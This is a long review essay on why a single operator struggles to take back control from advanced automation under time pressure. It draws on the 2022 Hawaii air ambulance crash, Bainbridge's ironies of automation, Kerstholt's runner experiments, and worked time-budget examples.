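# Time pressure and the limits of a single unaided operator in taking back control from advanced automation

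## What taking back control involves

A takeover is the return of control from an automated system to a person, lasting from the first warning until the situation is stable. Takeovers happen in aircraft, cars, power stations, chemical plants and software. Advanced automation carries out a whole task, including the decisions, for long periods without human input. Takeovers from it are the hardest because the person stepping in may know very little about what the system has been doing. Many of these systems are also dynamic, such as an aircraft or a market, and keep changing whether or not anyone acts, so the person works against a deadline.

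### An autopilot failure over the sea

On the night of 15 December 2022 an air ambulance left Maui to collect a patient on the neighbouring island of Hawaii. It carried one pilot, a nurse and a paramedic. A camera on the cockpit ceiling recorded the instruments, which let the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstruct the flight almost minute by minute. The account below follows the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

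The pilot switched on the autopilot shortly after take-off. At about 21:06, at 13,000 feet, a gyroscope failed. It fed both the autopilot and the pilot's attitude display, which shows pitch and bank when the pilot cannot see a horizon. The autopilot disconnected with a tone and a warning light, and the display went dark. The pilot now had to fly by hand. It was too dark over the water to see a horizon, so he had to rely on a second attitude indicator in front of the empty copilot's seat.

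A minute later the aircraft rolled 30 degrees to the right and came back level. The pilot did not declare an emergency or tell air traffic control what had failed, so the controller carried on as normal, telling the pilot to turn, descend and descend further, warning of other traffic, and giving a route to the next navigation point. The pilot answered each call. Between these exchanges, the aircraft banked left and right and began to lose height faster. About seven minutes after the failure it was in a 65-degree bank, and soon afterwards it hit the sea, killing all three people on board.

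This pilot was a single unaided operator, with no other person or decision aid to share the work of the takeover. The controller could have helped, even just by not talking to him, but did not know about the failure. Because of the failure, the pilot also lost much of his situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The concept comes from work by Mica Endsley in 1995. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) uses it to define “out of the loop”, a phrase that researchers had applied loosely for decades. The paper's definitions are based on physical control and monitoring. A driver who has the controls and monitors the situation is in the loop. One who has given up the controls but still monitors the situation is on the loop. A driver who is not monitoring it is out of the loop,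 even with both hands on the wheel, so taking hold of the controls is not enough to bring a driver back into the loop.

The flight clearly illustrates a takeover, but it is a poor test of what one person can do, partly because an autopilot is far simpler than advanced automation. The NTSB also attributed the accident mainly to the company, whose training and tracking had failed to correct the pilot's consistent lack of skill. He had failed three of his six checks there on the first attempt, and a better instrument pilot might well have landed. Still, the company's operating specifications allowed a lone pilot to carry patients only with a working autopilot, which suggests that the autopilot was doing much of a second pilot's work.

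### The stages of a takeover

In *Interrupted by my car?*, Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues (2019) treat a takeover as an interruption. They argue against seeing it as a single event and divide it into ten stages, including the later return to automation. Their list is most detailed about the beginning, and nuclear regulation is a better guide to the rest. In 2007, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, which covers what plant staff can do by hand during a fire. Its glossary defines an "action" to include diagnosing the problem, deciding what to do, fetching equipment, walking to the right place, performing the task, and checking that it worked. Combined, the two lists give roughly seven steps.

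The person has to notice the warning, or notice without one that something is wrong, as a driver might when the rain gets heavier. Then they have to leave whatever they were doing, which people rarely do all at once. Janssen and colleagues expect a driver who is writing an e-mail to glance up, judge that there is time, finish the sentence and glance up again.

Next the person has to learn the system's current state, including its speed, its position and what is nearby. Diagnosing the cause is a separate task. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) asked eight professional driving assessors to think aloud in a car that appeared to drive itself through Dutch traffic jams but was driven by a hidden human. The assessors wanted to check their surroundings immediately, and they also wanted to know why the car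 was handing back control. These two needs were distinct in the study, although eight experts provide limited evidence about ordinary drivers.

On the Hawaiian flight, the state was the bank angle and the cause was the gyroscope. The aircraft's handbook covered that case. It explained that a red flag on the attitude display means an attitude failure, and that the pilot should use the copilot's indicator. Diagnosis can be much harder. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, software that nobody had told the pilots about forced the nose down (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024, *The ironies of ‘human factors’*).

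The next step is option assessment, which means finding possible courses of action and judging their consequences before choosing one. The Hawaiian pilot could have accepted the controller's turns, asked to hold a steady heading, or declared an emergency. The NTSB thought that telling the controller about the problem would have limited radio traffic to what was necessary. After choosing, the person acts, checks the result, and returns to an earlier step if the result is bad.

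These steps overlap and can happen out of order. A pilot has to keep the wings level while reading the instruments, and a driver may brake before knowing why. But the steps compete for the operator's vision and attention, and each takes time.

### Time available and time required

The NRC's glossary defines available time as the time from the cue for an action to the moment when harm follows if nobody acts. For a takeover, available time has to end a little earlier, when a safe outcome is no longer possible. A car ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h has about a third of a second before impact, but the driver has no available time because nothing they do will prevent the crash. Driving researchers call their version the time budget.

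Time required is the time a given person needs to understand, choose, act and check in a given situation. Time pressure is the one divided by the other:

time pressure = time required ÷ time available

If the work takes 45 seconds and the person has 60, the ratio of time needed to time available is 0.75. If the person has only 30 seconds, the ratio is 1.5, and they cannot finish without leaving something out.

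Nobody knows the time required or the time available exactly, so IDHEAS-ECA, a later NRC method for estimating human error, gives each a probability distribution and calculates the chance, *P*t, that the time required will exceed the time available. *P*c is the chance of a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t). With invented values of 5% for *P*c and 20% for *P*t, that comes to 24%. A takeover that on average needs well under the time available can still fail fairly often. For the same reason, the NRC's fire guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

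Many driving experiments measure only "takeover time", the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input, which is usually a matter of seconds. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers' readiness, similarly describes a successful takeover as one in which drivers regain awareness, interpret the request and re-engage with the controls. Its description does not include choosing between options or checking the result.

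A takeover can end in disaster even when the driver's first input is fast. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 was driving on a Chinese expressway with its driver-assistance function on. According to Carscoops' timeline, the car warned of an obstacle at 22:44:24 and began to brake. The driver was steering and braking one second later, which is an excellent reaction time. Moments afterwards the car hit a concrete barrier, and all three occupants died. Its last recorded speed was 97 km/h. Fortune (2025) reported the same order of events, citing Xiaomi's first account, which also mentioned earlier alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel.

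The Hawaiian pilot had his aircraft level again within about a minute, but lost it several minutes later. Even in uneventful takeovers, operators still have work to do after their hands are back on the controls. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to watch the road ahead as much as they do in manual driving.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a much-cited explanation of why a trained person finds taking back control so hard. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits.

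The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so tries to remove them. The designer succeeds for the parts of the job that somebody can specify in advance, and the operator keeps the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to what help the operator needs with them. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

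Taking over requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge points out that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own recent clumsy input, and every correction adds to the work. Takeovers usually happen because something is already wrong with the plant, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to make operators less skilled and busier.

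Knowledge also fades without use. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice, and reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

Even an operator with both skill and knowledge needs a current picture of the process. As Bainbridge described it, this picture includes not only readings but also predictions and decisions that the operator has already made and can use when something changes. It takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act immediately has only minimal information to go on.

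That half-hour describes operators' working habits. Bainbridge did not measure the minimum time needed, and process plants differ from cars. But those operators presumably had the advantage of joining a plant that was running normally, with a colleague there to ask.

Bainbridge thought that operators could not keep their picture of the system up to date just by watching. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If a computer makes decisions faster than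 a person can and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge summed this up as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control can do. The paper argues from other people's studies and has no experiment of its own, so it does not show how large any of these effects is. Bainbridge ended by calling people "impressive problem solvers" when they work without time pressure, and less effective under it.

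### Planned and unplanned takeovers

What taking back control involves depends a good deal on how much notice the driver gets. A tunnel or a motorway exit is foreseeable, so the system can hand over in good time. In the Dutch experiment, an orange screen signalled a non-urgent takeover request before a tunnel and turned red only if the assessor did not respond. Other requests were red from the start, for instance when the gap to the car ahead grew too long.

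Janssen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented driver who is writing an e-mail as the car approaches roadworks. With 30 seconds' notice, the driver finishes the message, looks up now and then, sees that two lanes merge ahead, and takes over calmly. With 10 seconds, the driver drops the tablet and presses the button in time, but misses the merge, struggles to stay in lane and nearly crashes. The example shows that the driver would have spent most of the lost 20 seconds learning the state of the road, though it isn't evidence of how long drivers need.

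The gyroscope failure was fully unplanned. It gave the pilot no notice, and it took away both the automation and the instrument he most needed.

### Stabilising and diagnosing

An operator who is short of time can divide the work into stabilising and diagnosing. Stabilising means getting the system into a condition that will hold for a while, such as an aircraft flying with its wings level or a car steady in its lane. Diagnosing means finding out what went wrong. According to Bainbridge, stabilising needs manual skill and diagnosing needs thought, and an operator can sometimes "buy time" to think by using responses practised until they are nearly automatic. However, the practice has to cover every category of failure, so someone must have foreseen them all.

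Whether an operator can take back control in time depends on how fast the process goes wrong. Bainbridge would automate shutdown where it is simple and cheap. If the process can stay stable without intervention for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it fails within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. Where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it.

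The Hawaiian pilot levelled his aircraft once but did not manage to keep it level while answering the radio and setting the navigation equipment. Had he done so, he would have had far more than seven minutes, because the time available depends partly on how the operator uses the first part of it. Some systems cannot be stabilised to gain time, and some operators cannot stabilise them quickly enough. The operator then has to understand the problem, choose a response, act and check the result within the original deadline. Under what conditions can one person do all this in time without help?

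## Why time pressure is central in systems that keep changing

In a dynamic system, the time required for a takeover and the time available are rarely both fixed, which makes it hard to predict whether one person can finish in time. An aircraft goes on losing height while the pilot reads the instruments, so thinking uses up the time available. A worsening fault can also give the pilot more to think about, which adds to the time required.

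### How dynamic decisions differ from static ones

Most laboratory research on decisions has used static problems, such as comparing a few lotteries, in which the options stay the same however long the person takes. To add time pressure, the experimenter has to impose a deadline. In a dynamic problem, the deadline comes from the system itself. Kerstholt (1992), in *Decision making in a dynamic task environment*, measured time pressure by how fast the system was heading for a bad outcome.

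The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer, who did much to establish the study of dynamic decisions, used the example of a fire chief fighting forest fires. The fire spreads whether or not the chief gives an order. Each order limits later ones, because a crew at one fire is not free to go to the next. The chief also has to plan for the size of the fire when the crew arrives, since a crew big enough for the present fire may be too small in twenty minutes. The fire keeps changing while the chief decides, so an order that would have been right at first can be wrong by the time the chief gives it.

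At each moment the chief can act, look for more information or wait. Waiting is often sensible, because some problems clear up without help and others become easier to identify. But the faster the system changes, the riskier waiting becomes. Kerstholt's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship. In 1988 its crew detected an approaching aircraft and could not easily tell whether it was military or civilian. The commander had a few minutes to decide what to do. Waiting would have made the aircraft easier to identify, but it would also have put the ship in more danger if the aircraft was hostile. The commander fired, and the aircraft turned out to be an airliner.

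### When people stop waiting and act

Kerstholt, who worked at the Dutch research organisation TNO, turned this choice into a laboratory task. Students watched a graph of an imaginary runner's fitness, which started at 100 and sometimes began to fall. If it reached 0, the runner collapsed. Two declines in three were harmless and reversed by themselves. The rest came from dehydration, overheating or strain on the heart, and the runner collapsed unless the student gave the right treatment. Students could ask about each possible cause, but every answer took two to four seconds to arrive and kept the runner out of the race. A decline from 100 to 0 took 200, 100 or 50 seconds.

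Before running the experiment, Kerstholt calculated the effects of waiting, assuming that each question took 5 seconds and a treatment 10. Someone who waits until fitness has fallen to 25 asks no questions about harmless declines, because those have all reversed by then. On the slowest decline, this leaves 50 seconds, which is plenty. On the middle one, it leaves 25 seconds, and a student who needs all three questions runs out of time. On the fastest, it leaves 12.5 seconds, too little for even one question and a treatment, so every runner with a real problem collapses. Someone who asks at 75, 50 and 25 prevents every collapse at all three speeds, but spends about 13 seconds per decline on questions and treatments instead of 7.

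In the first experiment, 20 students competed for a bonus that went to whoever lost the least time. They began asking questions at roughly the same fitness level however fast the runner was declining. If that level was about 55, as Kerstholt suggests, they had 110 seconds left on the slowest declines and 27.5 on the fastest. Under pressure, they took about 8 seconds instead of 13 to get from the crucial answer to a treatment, and their doses were no less accurate. But this saved them only about 5 seconds, after losing about 80 by waiting for the same fitness level. The share of real problems they handled correctly fell from 95% to 78%.

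Kerstholt suspected that the bonus had encouraged risk-taking, and ran the task again with 20 more students who paid for each question and lost five guilders for each collapse. These students did start asking earlier on fast declines, but not early enough, and their success rate fell from 97% to 76%. On the fastest declines they lost 1.18 guilders on average. Kerstholt calculated that a student who always asked at 75, 50 and 25 would have lost 0.17 guilders. In both experiments, most collapses happened because students started asking too late.

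In *Decision making in a dynamic situation*, Kerstholt (1994) examined why time pressure matters in a system that keeps changing. Thirty students practised inferring causes from symptoms until they diagnosed 97% of cases correctly. They then had 25, 12.5 or 8.3 seconds to respond to each decline in a runner's condition. At each speed, they waited for about the same fraction of the available time before stepping in. As the time shortened, the share of runners who collapsed rose from 10% to 19% and then 29%.

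This time Kerstholt also varied how many declines were harmless. Students waited longer when false alarms were more common, and collapses rose from 10% when a quarter of the declines were false alarms to 31% when three quarters were. Some of that waiting was reasonable, since asking about a harmless decline wasted money. However, the students who saw the most false alarms also took longer to interpret the answers and diagnosed less accurately, which saved no money. Kerstholt guesses that they were bored. If operators of automated systems react the same way, frequent false alarms will leave them less time to respond to a real one and make them slower to diagnose it.

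The students asked at least one question before treating in about three quarters of cases. Kerstholt (1996), in *The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks*, describes this preference for a diagnosis before acting as a consistent finding, even where acting straight away would work better. It did work better in a version of the runner task that Kerstholt (1994) used in *Learning effects on strategy selection in a dynamic task environment*, where computer simulations showed that trying the three treatments in turn earned more money at every speed than asking first. About half of the 40 students still asked first, and extra practice did not change that. Each student in this version met only one speed, and those with less time stepped in after a smaller fraction of it, so people can adjust their timing to some extent. Wanting a diagnosis first is also a much better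 habit in a chemical plant, where a wrong action can do damage, than in a game where a wrong treatment costs one guilder.

The main advantage of a dynamic system is that people can try something and watch the result. Kerstholt and Pieters (1994) measured this advantage in *A comparison of decision making behaviour* by giving 36 students the same diagnosis problem in two forms. One group watched a fitness graph and could correct a wrong treatment, while the other had no graph and made a single diagnosis before a time bar filled up. With 16 seconds, the group with the graph earned more, although its diagnoses were less careful. With 4 seconds, the two groups earned the same. Correcting a mistake requires time for a second attempt, so people who rely on trial and error lose the chance to correct their mistakes when the system speeds up.

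The participants were students playing for small sums. Each decline was a fresh start, so the experiments don't capture how a fire chief's early orders restrict later ones. The students also watched the graph from the beginning, which gave them an advantage over someone who has been out of the loop.

### Trading accuracy for speed

A person who is short of time can also decide on less evidence. In psychologists' evidence-accumulation models, a person gathers evidence bit by bit and commits to an option when the evidence for it reaches a threshold. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) cites one such model, by Brown and Heathcote (2008), and notes that the threshold may drop under time constraints, making decisions faster but potentially less accurate.

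The diffusion model, a standard version for two options, shows how steep the price can be. Evidence drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate *v*, while random noise of strength *s* pushes it back and forth. The person decides when the evidence has moved a distance *a* towards either answer. The formulas are:

chance of error = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2*av*/*s*²))

average decision time = (*a* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

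Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. In an invented example, someone takes 10 seconds on average to decide and is wrong 5% of the time. Halving the threshold cuts the average to about 3.5 seconds and raises the error rate to 19%. Halving it again cuts the average to about a second and raises the error rate to 32%.

The person therefore has some control over the time required. In the NRC's formula for the overall chance of failure, hurrying lowers *P*t, the chance of running out of time, but raises *P*c, the chance of a mistake. Some hurrying is usually worthwhile when the deadline is close, because even a perfect decision fails if it comes too late.

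People seem to change how they decide under time pressure. In *Dynamic reasoning and time pressure*, 46 people made investment decisions under four levels of time pressure. The experiment tested predictions from Decision Field Theory, an accumulation model. The paper describes a transition from analytical thinking to responses based on experience.

The models only partly fit the results of the runner experiments. Students with less time asked fewer questions, as they would if their threshold had dropped. But the 1994 group interpreted the answers no worse on fast declines than on slow ones, and in Kerstholt and Pieters' study people interpreted them better under pressure, apparently because they tried harder. Most of the extra failures in 1992 came from lateness. So a deadline does not always make people think badly, at least while they have effort to spare.

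The models also leave out much of what happens in a takeover. In their simplest form, they assume the person already knows the options and that old evidence stays valid. A pilot may have to come up with the options first, and an altitude reading from 20 seconds ago may be badly out of date.

### Stress and expertise

Time pressure also causes stress. According to the review by Neerincx and colleagues, which is mainly about planning for teams of people and AI agents, stress can impair memory, narrow attention, reduce the number of alternatives people consider and make them more committed to their first choice. Stress can start before the deadline is close, because people react to the pressure they expect.

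Most of these effects concern option assessment. An operator who attends only to the loudest alarm may miss the reading that explains it, and one who has settled on the first idea may not look for another. Narrow attention can also help if the operator is looking at the right thing. The effect on risk is less consistent. Kerstholt summarizes earlier research with imposed deadlines as showing that people under time pressure took fewer risks and gave more weight to negative evidence. In the runner task, participants took more risks as time grew shorter, by waiting, so results from one kind of task may not carry over to another.

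Expertise offsets some of this. Neerincx and colleagues point out that experts develop rules of thumb that can work well under uncertainty, and an expert who recognises a familiar pattern can often skip comparing options. Kerstholt's training study offers weak experimental support. Half of the students practised for 15 minutes, and the other half for 30 minutes with continuous feedback on their earnings. Time pressure made only the less-trained students worse at interpreting symptoms, but the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07), and half an hour of practice is too little to produce expertise. The better-trained students also worked faster and saved more runners, and these differences were clearer.

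The benefit of experience depends on how closely the emergency resembles what the expert has seen before. In *Now you see it, now you don’t*, Clewley and Nixon (2021) tested 65 airline pilots on events that varied in how typical they were. People generally recognise typical examples of a category more easily than odd ones, and Clewley and Nixon concluded that this gap widens when the event keeps changing. Some failures never settle into a steady state. A warning may come on, go off and come back, so the pilot has no stable pattern to compare with memory. Operators most need their experience when automation cannot handle a failure, but such failures are quite likely to be unusual, so that experience may be least useful then.

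### Hollnagel's control modes

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model gives a broader account of what happens as time runs short. The model has four modes of control. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) summarises them roughly as follows.

| Control mode | Time, as the person sees it | Goals | Checking of results | Choice of action |
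|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Abundant | Several | Elaborate | From models and predictions |
| Tactical | Adequate | Several, but limited | Detailed | From plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | Just adequate | One or two, competing | Concrete | From habit and association |
| Scrambled | Inadequate | One | Rudimentary | Random |

After an engine failure, a pilot in strategic control might compare two airports and think about the weather at each in an hour. In tactical control, the pilot would follow the checklist. In opportunistic control, the pilot would deal with whichever warning stood out, and in scrambled control, the pilot would move switches with little idea of what effect that would have.

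The time in the table is the time people believe they have. A pilot who has minutes but thinks only seconds remain can end up in scrambled control. Scrambled control is also hard to leave, because people in it barely check the results of their actions and so learn little from them.

Woltjer and colleagues applied the scheme to airline crews in a simulated Boeing 747. After a bird strike, one engine failed and two others surged and stalled until the crew reduced thrust on them. The researchers classified how nine crews managed their engines and compared this with a separate score for how many of the expected actions each crew carried out. A crew between tactical and strategic control scored 71%, and one between scrambled and opportunistic control scored 29%. The classifications and scores matched only loosely, since an opportunistic crew and a tactical crew both scored 57%.

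The researchers judged each crew's control mode partly by how much time it appeared to have, so the study cannot show that a shortage of time causes the mode to change. The study is more informative about how crews gained or lost time. All the crews faced the same bird strike, but some created adequate time for themselves, while another left itself too little by making a short turn. These were crews of two, and a lone pilot would have had to create that time while also doing a colleague's work.

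### How a developing fault adds to the work

Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, argue that the operator's job usually grows during a real emergency. A fault in one part of a system disturbs the parts connected to it, and each disturbance sets off its own alarms. The operator then has more to watch, more possible explanations to consider and more plans to revise. The operator also has to inform other people and may need to bring in specialists, so coordination work grows along with the mental work. Meanwhile, some decisions become irreversible.

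The main example is a hydraulic leak during a space shuttle launch. A few minutes into the ascent, controllers on the ground noticed that one of the shuttle's auxiliary power units was losing fluid. They first had to decide whether to abort. A quick calculation put the leak below the limit, so the ascent continued. They then had to tell the flight director and the other controllers, and plan a response before the shuttle reached orbit. They decided to shut down the power units in a different order, which would help show what was wrong, and told the astronauts about the change. Engineers and controllers of other systems then wanted details, and there was a series of meetings about what the leak meant for docking with the Mir space station and for the return to Earth.

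The diagnosis was obvious almost at once, and most of the work came afterwards, in dealing with the consequences. Mission control coped by bringing in more people, many of whom needed no briefing because they had followed the problem on the shared voice channels. A single unaided operator would have had to do the tasks one at a time or skip some of them.

In a hypothetical case, an operator has 90 seconds to do a job that takes 60, so time pressure, the ratio of time required to time available, is 0.67. If the operator hesitates for 20 seconds, 70 remain and the ratio rises to 0.86, which still leaves enough time. But if the fault spreads during the delay and adds 20 seconds of work, the ratio rises to 80 ÷ 70, or 1.14, and the operator no longer has enough time.

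Equipment meant to help can make this worse. Woods and Patterson describe "clumsy automation", a term from the aviation researcher Earl Wiener for devices that reduce work in quiet periods but add to it in busy ones. Early diagnostic expert systems, for instance, presented their explanation after they had finished reasoning, when the operator was already busy with the consequences of the fault. Checking the explanation against the other displays was one more task, and operators ignored the system.

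Woods and Patterson base their argument on observations of real and simulated incidents. They did not measure how fast the workload grows, and they say the rate differs between fields. Some faults also stay contained. But their account explains why a device or staffing level that looks adequate in a textbook failure may be inadequate in a messier one.

### Unpredictable deadlines

A deadline can be hard because it is close or because nobody knows when it will come. In the runner task, the students had little time, but they could see roughly how much was left because the graph fell in a straight line, a cue that many operators don't have.

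Suppose a hypothetical job takes 180 seconds. If the operator always has 200 seconds, the job always fits. If the time available is instead 100, 200 or 300 seconds, each equally likely, the average is still 200, but the job fails one time in three. A designer who checked only the average would see no difference between the two cases.

An unpredictable deadline does harm when the job normally fits with a little time to spare, which is presumably what designers aim for. It can help when the job would normally take too long. A 220-second job would never fit into a fixed 200 seconds, but it would fit one time in three with the variable deadline.

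The operator can also choose how to work. Suppose that the careful method takes 180 seconds and goes wrong 5% of the time, and that a hurried method takes 90 seconds and goes wrong 25% of the time. These figures are invented too. The chances of success are:

| Time available | Careful method | Hurried method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0% | 75% |
| 200 seconds | 95% | 75% |
| 300 seconds | 95% | 75% |
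| Average | 63% | 75% |

With a reliable 200 seconds, the operator should be careful and will succeed 95% of the time. With the unpredictable deadline, it is better to hurry every time, although success falls to 75% and the hurry is unnecessary two times in three. An operator who knew the deadline on each occasion could hurry only when necessary and would succeed 88% of the time, a gain of 13 percentage points with no extra time.

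An operator who misjudges the deadline does worse still, and how much worse depends on the direction of the error. Someone who has 100 seconds but believes there are 300 chooses the careful method and is certain to fail, when hurrying would have worked 75% of the time. If there are 300 seconds and the operator believes there are 100, hurrying lowers the chance of success from 95% to 75%. With these figures it is safer to assume that time is short. It can be safer to assume that there is more time when a hasty action is irreversible and catastrophic, as it was on the Vincennes.

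An operator can easily overestimate the time available when automatic control is hiding a fault, as Bainbridge warned it can, because the readings still look normal. Checking how much time there really is also takes time. In the example, the operator can spend at most 10 seconds on this, because after that even the hurried method would take too long to meet the shortest deadline.

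## Why one person may be unable to finish the work in time

Some steps of a takeover can overlap, but those that need the most thought, such as diagnosing a fault and comparing ways to deal with it, mostly have to happen one after another, so a lone operator may not have time for them all.

### Limits of memory and attention

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, such as an altitude, the latest radio instruction and a half-finished calculation. Cowan (2001) estimated that it holds about four items when people cannot rehearse or group them. Experts can hold more information by grouping related items. To an experienced pilot, "engine failure after take-off" is one item that comes with expected readings and actions. An unfamiliar failure removes much of this advantage, because the pilot has no ready-made group for the readings and has to remember them one by one.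 The pilot can look at the instruments again, but each look takes time.

Air traffic controllers have similar limits. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report on automation by a US National Research Council panel, lists four weaknesses of skilled controllers. They can miss rare, unexpected events, they tend to see what they expect to see, and they have trouble predicting complicated flight paths and holding information in working memory while they solve a problem. All four weaknesses matter in a takeover. The panel added that controllers can solve problems very effectively when they have accurate information that stays in view, so a good display can make up for some of these limits.

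People also have to make demanding decisions one at a time. In a common laboratory task, a person presses one key in response to a tone and another in response to a letter that appears shortly after. The closer together the two signals are, the longer the second response takes. The psychologist Harold Pashler attributed this delay to a bottleneck in which people can perceive two signals at once but choose only one response at a time. If each choice takes 0.3 seconds and the second signal comes 0.1 seconds after the first, the second choice has to wait about 0.2 seconds.

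These delays are tiny, and with enough practice at simple tasks they can almost disappear. The decisions in a takeover take longer and are much less practised. An operator can switch between them, but time spent on one delays the others, and after each switch the operator has to remember where they had got to. The Hawaiian pilot had to switch like this every time the controller called.

### Choosing between alternatives

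Having more alternatives slows a choice. The Hick–Hyman law, which the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman established in the early 1950s, describes by how much. If a person has to respond to one of *n* equally likely signals, each with its own response, then:

average reaction time = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*

Here *a* is the time taken to perceive the signal and move, and *b* is the extra time for each doubling of the number of signals. With invented values of 0.2 seconds for *a* and 0.15 seconds for *b*, the person takes 0.35 seconds with two signals, 0.5 with four and 0.65 with eight. If some signals are more likely than others, the average time falls, but people respond more slowly to the rare ones, which usually include takeover warnings.

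The Hick–Hyman law applies to choices that people have already learnt. Practice makes *b* smaller, and so do natural pairings, such as pressing a key with the finger that feels a vibration. The law does not cover finding options or working out their consequences, which make up most of option assessment. A pilot choosing an airport must consider the weather, runway and fuel for each one. If each airport takes 40 seconds, going from two airports to four adds 80 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds under the law with the values above.

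The operator spends much of the time forecasting. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, describe an imagined future system that has to keep two aircraft at least five nautical miles apart when their paths cross at the same altitude. The most efficient solution is a slight right turn by one aircraft, but that would bring it too close to airspace that another controller manages. A left turn avoids this but makes the flight longer. A human controller might call the neighbouring controller and ask permission for the right turn. To compare these options, the controller has to forecast where both aircraft will be after each turn and guess how the neighbour will answer, before the aircraft reaches the last point at which turning would work.

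Other traffic adds to the forecasting because *n* aircraft form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten aircraft form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Controllers can ignore most pairs, such as aircraft at very different altitudes, but they need a current picture of the traffic to know which ones. Someone who has not been following the traffic has to build that picture first.

### An example with 200 seconds

In this invented emergency, the operator has 200 seconds. Getting oriented takes 20 seconds and diagnosing the fault takes 60. Assessing each of the three options takes 40 seconds. Communication and carrying out the chosen action take 30 seconds each. The table shows how long the job takes depending on who does it.

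| Who does the work | Time required | Time required ÷ time available |
|---|---|---|
| One person, assessing three options | 260 seconds | 1.30 |
| Two people, one of whom needs a briefing | 220 seconds | 1.10 |
| Two people who have both followed events | 190 seconds | 0.95 |
| One expert, assessing one option | 180 seconds | 0.90 |

The person working alone needs 60 seconds more than the time available. This assumes that no tasks overlap, nothing goes wrong and the fault does not spread.

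A partner who knows nothing about the problem must first be briefed, which reduces the time saved. The first person spends 80 seconds on orientation and diagnosis and 30 on the briefing, then assesses two options in 80 seconds while the partner assesses the third and handles the communication in 70. The action takes another 30 seconds. The partner relieves the first person of 70 seconds of work, but the briefing takes 30, so the pair saves only 40 seconds and still finishes late. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that they can compare their conclusions instantly and that the partner can handle the communication before they have chosen an option. The partner could declare an emergency that early, but could not request a particular runway.

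If the partner has been following events, they need no briefing and the pair finishes with 10 seconds to spare. The partner has to accept the diagnosis without discussion, because even a short disagreement would use up those 10 seconds. The partner might also help with the diagnosis, which would save time not included in the example.

Adding people has diminishing returns. With three helpers who all need the briefing, the team can assess all three options and communicate at the same time, which brings the total to 180 seconds. A fourth helper would not reduce it further, because orientation, diagnosis, the briefing and the action still happen one after another.

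The result depends as much on the deadline as on the people. With 270 seconds, the person working alone would finish. With 230, adding the partner who needs a briefing would be enough, and with 170, none of the four arrangements in the table would meet the deadline.

### Experts who do not compare options

The expert in the table saves 80 seconds by assessing one option instead of three. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein suggests that many experts work this way. In the 1980s, Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult fires. In about four fifths of the 156 decisions they examined, the commander recognised the kind of situation and acted on that basis. Commanders compared options side by side in fewer than one in eight.

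Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. The commander sees that a fire resembles a familiar type, and so recalls what to watch for, what will probably happen next and what usually works. The commander then imagines taking that action in the present case, and takes it if it seems likely to work. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it or imagines another. The commander stops looking at the first option that is good enough.

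For an expert like this, the argument that one person lacks the capacity for the work is much weaker. Reports of experts handling emergencies alone are therefore not surprising, and counting every conceivable option would exaggerate the time they need. But the 180 seconds in the example assumes that the first option works. If it doesn't, the expert has to assess another, and the total rises to 220 seconds. Suppose that each option the expert thinks of has an 80% chance of being workable. On average, the expert then assesses 1.25 options and needs 190 seconds, which is within the limit, but still finishes late one time in five.

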